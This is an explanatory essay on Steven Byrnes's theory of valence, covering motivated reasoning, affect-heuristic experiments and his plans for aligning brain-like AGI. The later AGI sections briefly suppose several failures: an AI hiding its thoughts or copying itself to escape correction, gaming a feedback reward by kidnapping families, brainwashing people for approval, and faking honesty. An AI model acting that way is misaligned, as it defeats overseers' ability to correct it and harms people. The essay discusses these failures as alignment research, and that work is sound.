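A commenter under Byrnes's post raised a different objection, that rumination is not an exception. The commenter thought brains exist mainly to prevent bad things from happening, and said their own mind always comes up with things that could go wrong and is extremely good at it. Byrnes's theory allows for such people, since anxiety can drive a search that valence would otherwise stop. But if they are common, the widget example describes only some designers.

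### What keeps the bias in check

Anxiety can therefore make people look for their own mistakes, and Byrnes thinks a slight, occasional worry about publishing something wrong improves his writing. But he doesn't recommend anxiety as a method. He advises making the thought of being wrong less unpleasant, for example by not building one's identity around one's opinions, and making the thought of checking more attractive, for example by taking pride in always asking how one's plans might fail.

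In the widget example, suppose this pride is worth +5 and the failure, the hinge and the pride each get a third of the designer's attention. The valence is then (−4 + 1 + 5) / 3, or about +0.7, and the designer keeps searching. If failure were less unpleasant, at −2 instead of −4, the valence would be about +1.3.

People often pick up such habits without trying. Byrnes notes that hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because those who get it wrong get wet, and their brains learn from it. A mistaken political opinion usually does no direct harm to the person who holds it, so nothing corrects the habits that led to it. This part of the theory would be fairly easy to test, because it predicts less bias wherever mistakes quickly affect the people who make them.

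### Valence as something the brain senses

The second route depends on Byrnes's claim that the thought generator receives valence as sense data. If it does, the brain can use valence to sort things into categories, just as it uses colour or smell. Some categories, such as "bird", hardly depend on valence, since people like some birds and dislike others. Other categories depend on it heavily. A "pest" or a "roadblock" is partly a thing one doesn't want, and a "cult" is partly a close-knit group that one disapproves of.

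Byrnes sees nothing wrong with using "cult" in this way. The confusion starts when people insist that the word describes only the group itself. He remarks that checklists for spotting a cult never include "the group is bad." The same process leads people to say that bad examples of religion aren't really religion, so two people who feel differently about religion are, in a sense, using one word for two concepts.

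People find it hard to keep their feelings out of a judgment, even when they try. Suppose someone asks whether Ahmed is a talented ballet dancer, meaning only his skill. "Talented" is a category of things people mostly like, so to anyone who dislikes Ahmed, he will seem to fit it a little less well. People can learn to correct for this, and Byrnes thinks they may even correct too much, which is one reason he finds experiments on the subject hard to interpret.

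Byrnes suspects that the brain evolved to sort things this way because the point of a world-model is to make good decisions, and valence is how the brain tells good decisions from bad ones. One commenter doubted that valence has to be an input, arguing that the brain could form the same categories by observing its own thoughts after the fact. If so, "cult" would still depend on disapproval, but for a different reason, so the examples can't show which explanation is right.

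### Judging risks and benefits

Psychologists have measured something similar. The halo effect is the tendency to let a general impression of a person influence judgements about their particular qualities. The affect heuristic is using one's overall feeling about something as a shortcut to answer a factual question about it. Byrnes treats the two as the same thing.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, investigated why people tend to see risky technologies as useless and useful ones as safe. They expected riskier technologies to actually be more useful, because society would probably ban anything both dangerous and useless.

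In their first experiment, 54 psychology students in Australia rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, for risk and for benefit. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds per item, and the other 26 could take as long as they liked. If people fall back on their feelings when they have little time to think, the hurried group should show a stronger negative correlation between the two ratings. When the researchers calculated the correlation across students for each item, it averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the other. When they calculated it across items for each student, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and borderline statistically significant.

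The second experiment tested cause and effect. American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. One group's texts argued that the risks were high, another's that the risks were low, a third's that the benefits were high, and a fourth's that the benefits were low. (The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place and 219 in another; the four groups add up to 219.) Students who read that the risks of nuclear power were low reduced their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefits.

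The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four kinds of text had the predicted effect on people's rating of the quality the text didn't mention.

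| The text argued that | Rating it didn't mention | Predicted change | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| risks are high | benefit | down | −1.01 |
| risks are low | benefit | up | +0.74 |
| benefits are high | risk | down | −0.62 |
| benefits are low | risk | up | −0.14 |

Byrnes accepts the results but interprets them differently. People love to talk about whether things are good or bad, so they may hear a question about how "beneficial" preservatives are as a question about whether preservatives are good overall. The affect heuristic would then be a misunderstanding between the researchers and the people they asked. Finucane and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that people might work out a net benefit by weighing risks against benefits. They used time pressure to rule it out, because it leaves people less time for weighing. But that doesn't rule out Byrnes's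 explanation, because people in a hurry are more likely to misread a question.

His reading easily explains the top two rows of the table. Anyone who takes "beneficial" to mean "good" should give a higher rating after learning that something is safe. The bottom two rows are harder to explain. The text about high benefits lowered the risk ratings, which shouldn't happen if people take "risky" literally. But if they take it to mean "bad", the text about low benefits should have raised the ratings, and it didn't. The affect heuristic doesn't easily explain that last row either. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of small benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people may know that useless technologies are seldom dangerous. They also suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and they stress that neither their study nor the original shows that feelings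 cause the effect. Asking survey participants for something countable, such as deaths per year, would leave less room for misunderstanding.

Byrnes also argues that going by a general impression can be sound reasoning. Good qualities often occur together, so a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres. This is partly because of how brains assign valence. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would come to dislike purple shirts, and that dislike would then help predict who is dangerous. Even with made-up words, if someone likes "fleeps" and dislikes "floops", that is slight evidence that a fleep isn't a kind of floop.

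Byrnes is right that valence carries information, but we can't tell from his argument how much weight to give it. Using valence as evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. A person who dislikes nuclear power because of its accidents may conclude from the dislike that it produces little electricity, and then dislike it more for that reason.

### How large the bias is, and where it comes from

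Byrnes doesn't estimate how much any of this distorts people's beliefs, but Herd tries to in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, published on 5 May 2026. From the studies he reviewed, he estimates that people typically rate evidence 8–16% higher when it suits them. They are almost twice as likely to choose articles that support their view, and they remember supporting arguments up to about 10% better, though some studies find no difference or the reverse.

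His main point is that these effects compound. He multiplies together a factor for each stage of thinking, including the choice of how to frame a question, then roughly doubles the effect to allow for the influence of other people. By this estimate, a typical thinker ends up 86% sure of something that deserves 50%. The figure is 69% for someone who takes care to read both sides and 58% for someone who works hard against every bias.

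Herd calls these estimates very rough, and his figures for framing are guesses. The choice of evidence contributes more to the typical thinker's total than all the other stages combined, which fits the importance Byrnes gives it. But Herd's calculation assumes that reading twice as many articles for a view as against it roughly doubles the odds a person gives that view. That assumption isn't justified, especially if the articles repeat each other or the reader takes into account that they chose them.

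Herd also questions how much of the bias comes from motivation. In a 2023 comment on *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, he wrote that valence was the source of the most important cognitive biases. While researching the 2026 post, he came to give more weight to other causes. People who start from different beliefs can disagree about the same evidence without any motive to do so. He cites a 2025 proof by Little that an observer who knows only a proxy for someone's motives, such as their political party, can't tell whether that person is motivated or just started from different beliefs. Experiments that create the motive, as Dawson and colleagues did, are better evidence. There are few of them, but because of them Herd thinks a good part of the bias is motivated.

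Some evolutionary psychologists think self-deception has a purpose: it is easier to persuade others of a self-serving claim if you believe it yourself. Byrnes thinks this is probably true to some extent, but he doubts that the bias needs a purpose. He sees it as a side effect of using one system to choose both actions and what to think about, so he expects some of it in AGI too. Herd takes a position somewhere in between, arguing that it is often useful to believe what your neighbours believe, since your vote will almost never change an election but your opinions can lose you friends. With unlimited mental capacity, people could believe the truth and say whatever was useful, but keeping track of both is too much work.

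A commenter under Herd's post suggested that humans evolved to think as a group. A tribe could correct its members' errors, but this is harder now that people can choose to hear only from those who agree with them.

If self-deception is for persuading others, it should be strongest where there is someone to persuade. Byrnes's theory predicts it wherever doubt is unpleasant and mistakes have no quick consequences, even in private. His theory is favoured by the cases of the designer who avoids looking for flaws in a widget, who may have nobody to convince, and the people who searched harder for evidence that they would not die early, who probably had no audience in mind. Political opinions, where the bias does the most harm, fit both accounts equally well.

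## What the theory implies for the motivation of an AGI

If valence determines what a mind pursues, the builders of a brain-like AGI could try to give it good motives by setting its valences. Byrnes proposed this before he wrote the series, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), and the series refers readers to that post for its main application. "Alignment" here means getting an AI to want what its designers intend. Byrnes calls the plan mediocre because it aims only for a future much better than today's world, and he has no plan for reaching the best possible one.

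### Making an AGI love human flourishing

Byrnes would motivate an AGI by giving its concept "human flourishing" a high valence. He illustrates this with a person who has never thought much about the moon until someone they idolise says that it is awesome. The remark raises the valence of "the moon" in their mind, and that change alone makes them a moon-lover. They may then collect moon trading cards or volunteer for a NASA mission, and they would certainly oppose anyone who wanted to blow the moon up.

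The programmers first train the AGI as if they cared only about its abilities. Once it has seen enough human language, it will have the concept of "human flourishing", which it needs to understand people who use the phrase. To find the concept, the programmers might show the AGI videos and record which of its artificial neurons become active when a character says the phrase. Those neurons could instead represent "someone saying the words", so the programmers also study when else the neurons are active and what they connect to. The programmers then edit the valence guess so that the concept gets an extremely high value, and perhaps set everything else to zero.

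An AGI that valued only human flourishing could still look after itself in principle. Suppose flourishing has a valence of +100 and recharging a battery has a valence of 0. If the AGI thinks "I'll recharge, and eventually that will help people flourish", and a tenth of its attention is on flourishing, the thought scores +10 and the AGI plugs itself in. Byrnes doubts that a real system could work this out every time. He would let the learning rule give useful habits some valence of their own while the old valences fade. In 2025 he added that the programmers would have to prevent the desire for flourishing from ever fading and any other desire from becoming comparably strong.

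Byrnes considered two other targets. The first was "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He rejected it because he couldn't say what it would look like in practice and so didn't see how an AGI could recognise it. The second was "I am being helpful and accepting correction". To find that concept, the programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful, and they couldn't tell from its behaviour whether it was sincere.

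Byrnes sees many ways the plan could fail. The edit has to come after the AGI understands flourishing but before it can hide its thoughts or make backup copies of itself, and he can only hope such a period will exist. Habits that began as a means to flourishing might become goals in their own right. The AGI might also stop people from turning themselves into something beyond human, because "transhuman flourishing" is a poor match for the concept. Its motives would be unlike those of any person or animal, so we have no experience to help us predict what it would do.

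Byrnes dismisses the worry that the AGI would trick itself into believing that "flourishing" means, say, hydrogen, because it would judge any plan to change its own mind by its current valences. Similarly, someone who loves the moon would not want to be fooled into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) picked the plan as one of the two best it had found because the plan was unusually specific and practical. It also warned that a promising but untested plan gives developers an excuse to proceed at full speed.

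### Why Byrnes lost confidence in the plan

At the end of the series, Byrnes wrote that his work on how valence gets into concepts had made him more pessimistic about the plan, "although not very strongly", but he didn't explain why. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which he published in August 2025, makes an argument that is probably the reason. It cites the same part of the third post, but Byrnes doesn't connect it to his earlier remark, so the link is inferred.

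Byrnes argues that "human flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When people ask whether some strange future would count as flourishing, they imagine it from several angles and notice whether it seems good to them. Their innate drives contribute to the answer each time, so the concept seems to work even in situations nobody has met. An AGI without those drives would have only the associations it had learned, so Byrnes expects it to make mistakes that people would find surprisingly blatant.

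Other targets have the same problem. If the AGI valued being helpful and accepting correction, helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist to lose their faith would fit part of that concept and conflict with the rest. A person would think it over until they had a feeling about it. Byrnes doesn't know what the AGI would do. It might choose one side of the conflict almost at random, or it might replace the confused concept with new ones that have no valence and so end up indifferent to people.

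Byrnes has since had doubts about this argument too. When a reader challenged the post, he replied that he might have been thinking about the point "kinda wrong", and in December 2025 he was still confused about the whole subject. But the plan's basic difficulty doesn't depend on this argument. Concepts change as a mind learns, and the programmers couldn't control how the AGI understood "flourishing" afterwards.

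Letting the AGI's desires keep changing through learning causes a different problem. The learning rule fits valence guesses ever more closely to the reward function, including its flaws. If the reward function counts positive feedback from people, the AGI may discover that it can get more by kidnapping their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. He uses "under-sculpting" for learning that stops too early, as in the mediocre plan. An AGI might also choose to stop its desires from changing, much as Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. That would preserve its desires whether they were good or bad.

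### Does moral reflection have one answer?

Byrnes doubts that there is a single conclusion that people would reach after enough reflection, so an AGI may not be able to settle hard cases by working out what that conclusion would be. His doubt comes from his explanation of moral reasoning in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*.

Someone who wants to do the right thing may picture a child suffering, remind themselves not to rush to judgement, and wonder what their friends would think if they could read minds. Each thought has a valence, and some of the resulting preferences conflict. The brain keeps updating both beliefs and desires as the person weighs them. An argument persuades only if it appeals to something the listener already likes or dislikes. If you tell people their trousers should have an even number of belt loops because an odd number would be bad, they will ask why. They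 are more likely to listen if you tell them a principle would bring justice to the oppressed. Byrnes traces the appeal of such justice to innate social drives.

Moral reflection changes its own rules as it goes along, unlike mathematics, where the axioms settle what can be proved regardless of the order people work in. A person who comes to like "trust your gut" will judge the next argument differently from one who comes to like "be consistent", so two people who start out alike could end up with very different views. Byrnes thinks some people might keep cycling between views and never settle. He also expects people to differ because their drives differ in strength. For example, compassion may outweigh the wish for revenge in one person but not in another.

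Byrnes worries that CEV, even as an ideal, could be defined in detail in many equally plausible ways, with importantly different results. He has the same worry about a "Long Reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would work out its values before making irreversible choices. The outcome might depend on who ran the discussion and under what rules, and there is no obvious way to tell which rules are right. He says he has low confidence in these doubts, and they don't weaken his wish to avoid a future full of torture and slavery.

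One commenter expects most people's morality to converge under good conditions, though perhaps not completely. They think much bad moral reasoning is inconsistent or based on confusion about how the world works, and that reflection would correct it. They think the remaining differences in drives would lead only to "slightly different flavors of fun". The commenter was confident enough to predict the broad outlines of morality in 2100 or 2200, provided humanity survives and superintelligence arrives, and offered to bet a thousandth of their future wealth on it.

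A correct prediction would be weak evidence of convergence, because history happens only once. Stronger evidence would require several groups to reflect separately, under different rules, and reach the same conclusions. The commenter also made an exception for people who use their greater intelligence to rationalise what they already believe. By Byrnes's account of motivated reasoning, that exception could apply to many people, since moral mistakes seldom have quick consequences for the person who makes them. But Byrnes hasn't shown that reflection would lead people to very different conclusions either. Where people end up could depend on the path their reflection takes, and nearly all of them could still reject slavery.

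### From wanting to be liked to Approval Reward

If human morality grows out of innate drives, programmers could give an AGI similar drives and let it form its own desires. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes this as the second of his two types of plan. The first type, which includes the mediocre plan, edits the valence guess, while the second designs the reward function that trains it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* agrees with him that alignment research can learn from how the brain's innate circuits teach the rest of the brain. By 2026 Byrnes was much more pessimistic about the first type, so valence now serves mainly as background to his work on drives.

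*[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring* (2024), which replaced an earlier version of the post, proposed his first candidate, an innate drive to feel liked. This drive makes it rewarding to think that someone you like also likes you. He argued that it had to be innate because it appears early in life and people can't switch it off, even when being liked brings them no benefit. He found the idea of an AGI with the full range of human status-seeking terrifying, but he thought this one drive might help an AGI follow norms, as it helps people.

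Byrnes has since abandoned most of that post. In 2025 he decided that the strength of the drive depends on how important the other person seems to you, rather than on how much you like them. He also withdrew the claim that if you like Alice and she skateboards, skateboarding itself will come to appeal to you. He now thinks it does at first, but the brain soon learns that only Alice's skateboarding is rewarding.

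In June 2026, Byrnes advised readers to skip the post. By then he thought an innate drive almost always overrides the valence guess when we think about another person. That undermines the post's central idea, that liking someone is just a learned positive valence for the concept of that person.

Byrnes has since replaced the drive to feel liked in his theory with Approval Reward, one of four drives that he attributes to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem (*Social drives 2*, 2025).

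| Drive | What feels good | Would Byrnes give it to an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | a friend is happy | probably, in some form |
| Approval Reward | a friend has good feelings about you | probably, in some form |
| Schadenfreude Reward | an enemy is suffering | no |
| Provocation Reward | an enemy has bad feelings about you | no |

Byrnes uses "friend" to include anyone you look up to. Approval Reward makes people want to be liked, but it also makes them seek credit, avoid blame and follow their friends' norms. Byrnes no longer treats these as ways of becoming popular. When you bring your friend Zoe good news, her pleasure is rewarding in itself, and that she may like you more is a bonus.

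Imagining someone's approval gives a weaker version of the reward that comes from actually receiving it. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine approval thousands of times a day without noticing, and that this is what we call pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud wearing a pair even when alone. In this way, other people's standards become part of a person's self-image and influence which desires the person is glad to have.

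This account covers a lot of familiar behaviour, but the evidence for it is mostly that it seems to fit. Nobody has identified the groups of neurons that Byrnes thinks mark people as friends or enemies. A commenter asked why people would punish others for harmless offences, such as unfashionable clothes, before anyone had learned that punishing wins approval. Byrnes answered that people first get angry at those who stand in their way, and others then learn to read such anger as a sign of what someone values. He admitted he hadn't worked out how the first step works.

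### An AGI that takes pride in honesty

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers what to do if someone has already built a brain-like AGI and others are at most a year or two behind. He leans towards giving the AGI modified versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counteract this by making the AGI care about people's wishes and about what kind of AGI it is.

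But wanting approval is risky in a powerful machine, because it could get more by brainwashing people. Human decency may also depend on the chance of getting caught, which would matter little to a superintelligence. Byrnes argues both sides. Against these worries, he points out that some people try to live up to a cartoon character or to Jesus, and they can't gain anything by manipulating a cartoon character. He concludes that pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if it develops in the right way.

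Byrnes distinguishes two ways pride can develop. Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends admire connoisseurs, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who do. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AGI because seeming honest wins as much approval as being honest and is probably easier to learn. He prefers the second, in which an AGI that innately hated confusion and loved understanding things might come to take pride in honesty and clear explanation.

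His favourite plan is therefore a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would study how to protect the world from an out-of-control superintelligence and tell people what it found, even if they didn't want to hear it. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but that his other ideas seem worse. People might ignore the AGI's advice. He is also unsure how the second route works in the brain, and his main example is his own temperament, which he acknowledges may be part of the plan's appeal.

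The AGI would also have to resist motivated reasoning. Byrnes expects any AGI that can steer its own thinking to be prone to it, for the same reason people are, but he argues that the AGI can learn to correct for it, as people do when they face the consequences of their mistakes.

Superintelligence is a bad subject for learning that lesson, because a mistake might not be noticed until it was too late. Byrnes suggests the AGI could earn people's trust through forecasting or mathematics. Those fields would also give it practice at catching its own errors, though the habit might not carry over to questions where nobody can check the answer. Pride in honesty would help with those questions.

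### Do language models have valence?

In the fourth post, Byrnes says that large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as Claude, "are not brain-like". They learn first by imitating human text, and he thinks this is the main reason they behave acceptably. He thinks people, by contrast, absorb culture because their innate drives make them want to. He guesses that LLMs will stop improving before they become what he calls AGI, which could run the world by itself. In December 2025 he conceded that they hadn't stopped improving yet, adding "But any day now, right?" A year later, they are still improving.

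A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argued that Claude can already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral questions by drawing on what people have written about morality and on training based on a written set of principles. The commenter thinks much of morality comes from culture and argument rather than instinct, because for most of history people saw slaves suffer every day and few objected. The commenter would rather have the world ruled by a being with Claude's morals than by a randomly selected human.

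Byrnes replied that today's LLMs are "basically fine", but he expects reinforcement learning to shape them more and more, and imitation less. He also expects competition to favour AIs that are more determined and more willing to bend rules, because AIs will have to get things done while adversaries try to manipulate them. Both concerns apply to today's agents, which developers train with reinforcement learning after the imitation stage, so neither depends on LLMs hitting a plateau or on anyone building a brain-like AGI.

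The mediocre plan is harder to apply to LLMs, because it needs a place where the system stores its desires. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but never has, so the desire exists in his brain separately from anything he has done. He thinks a brain-like AGI would have the same clear separation between desires and actions, but that the separation is blurry in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training LLMs. In a comment under *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, the commenter, apparently Byrnes, writes that the plan "could plausibly become directly relevant" if LLMs changed enough. He considers training on human feedback only a very small step in that direction, and withholds the details because they could be dangerous to share.
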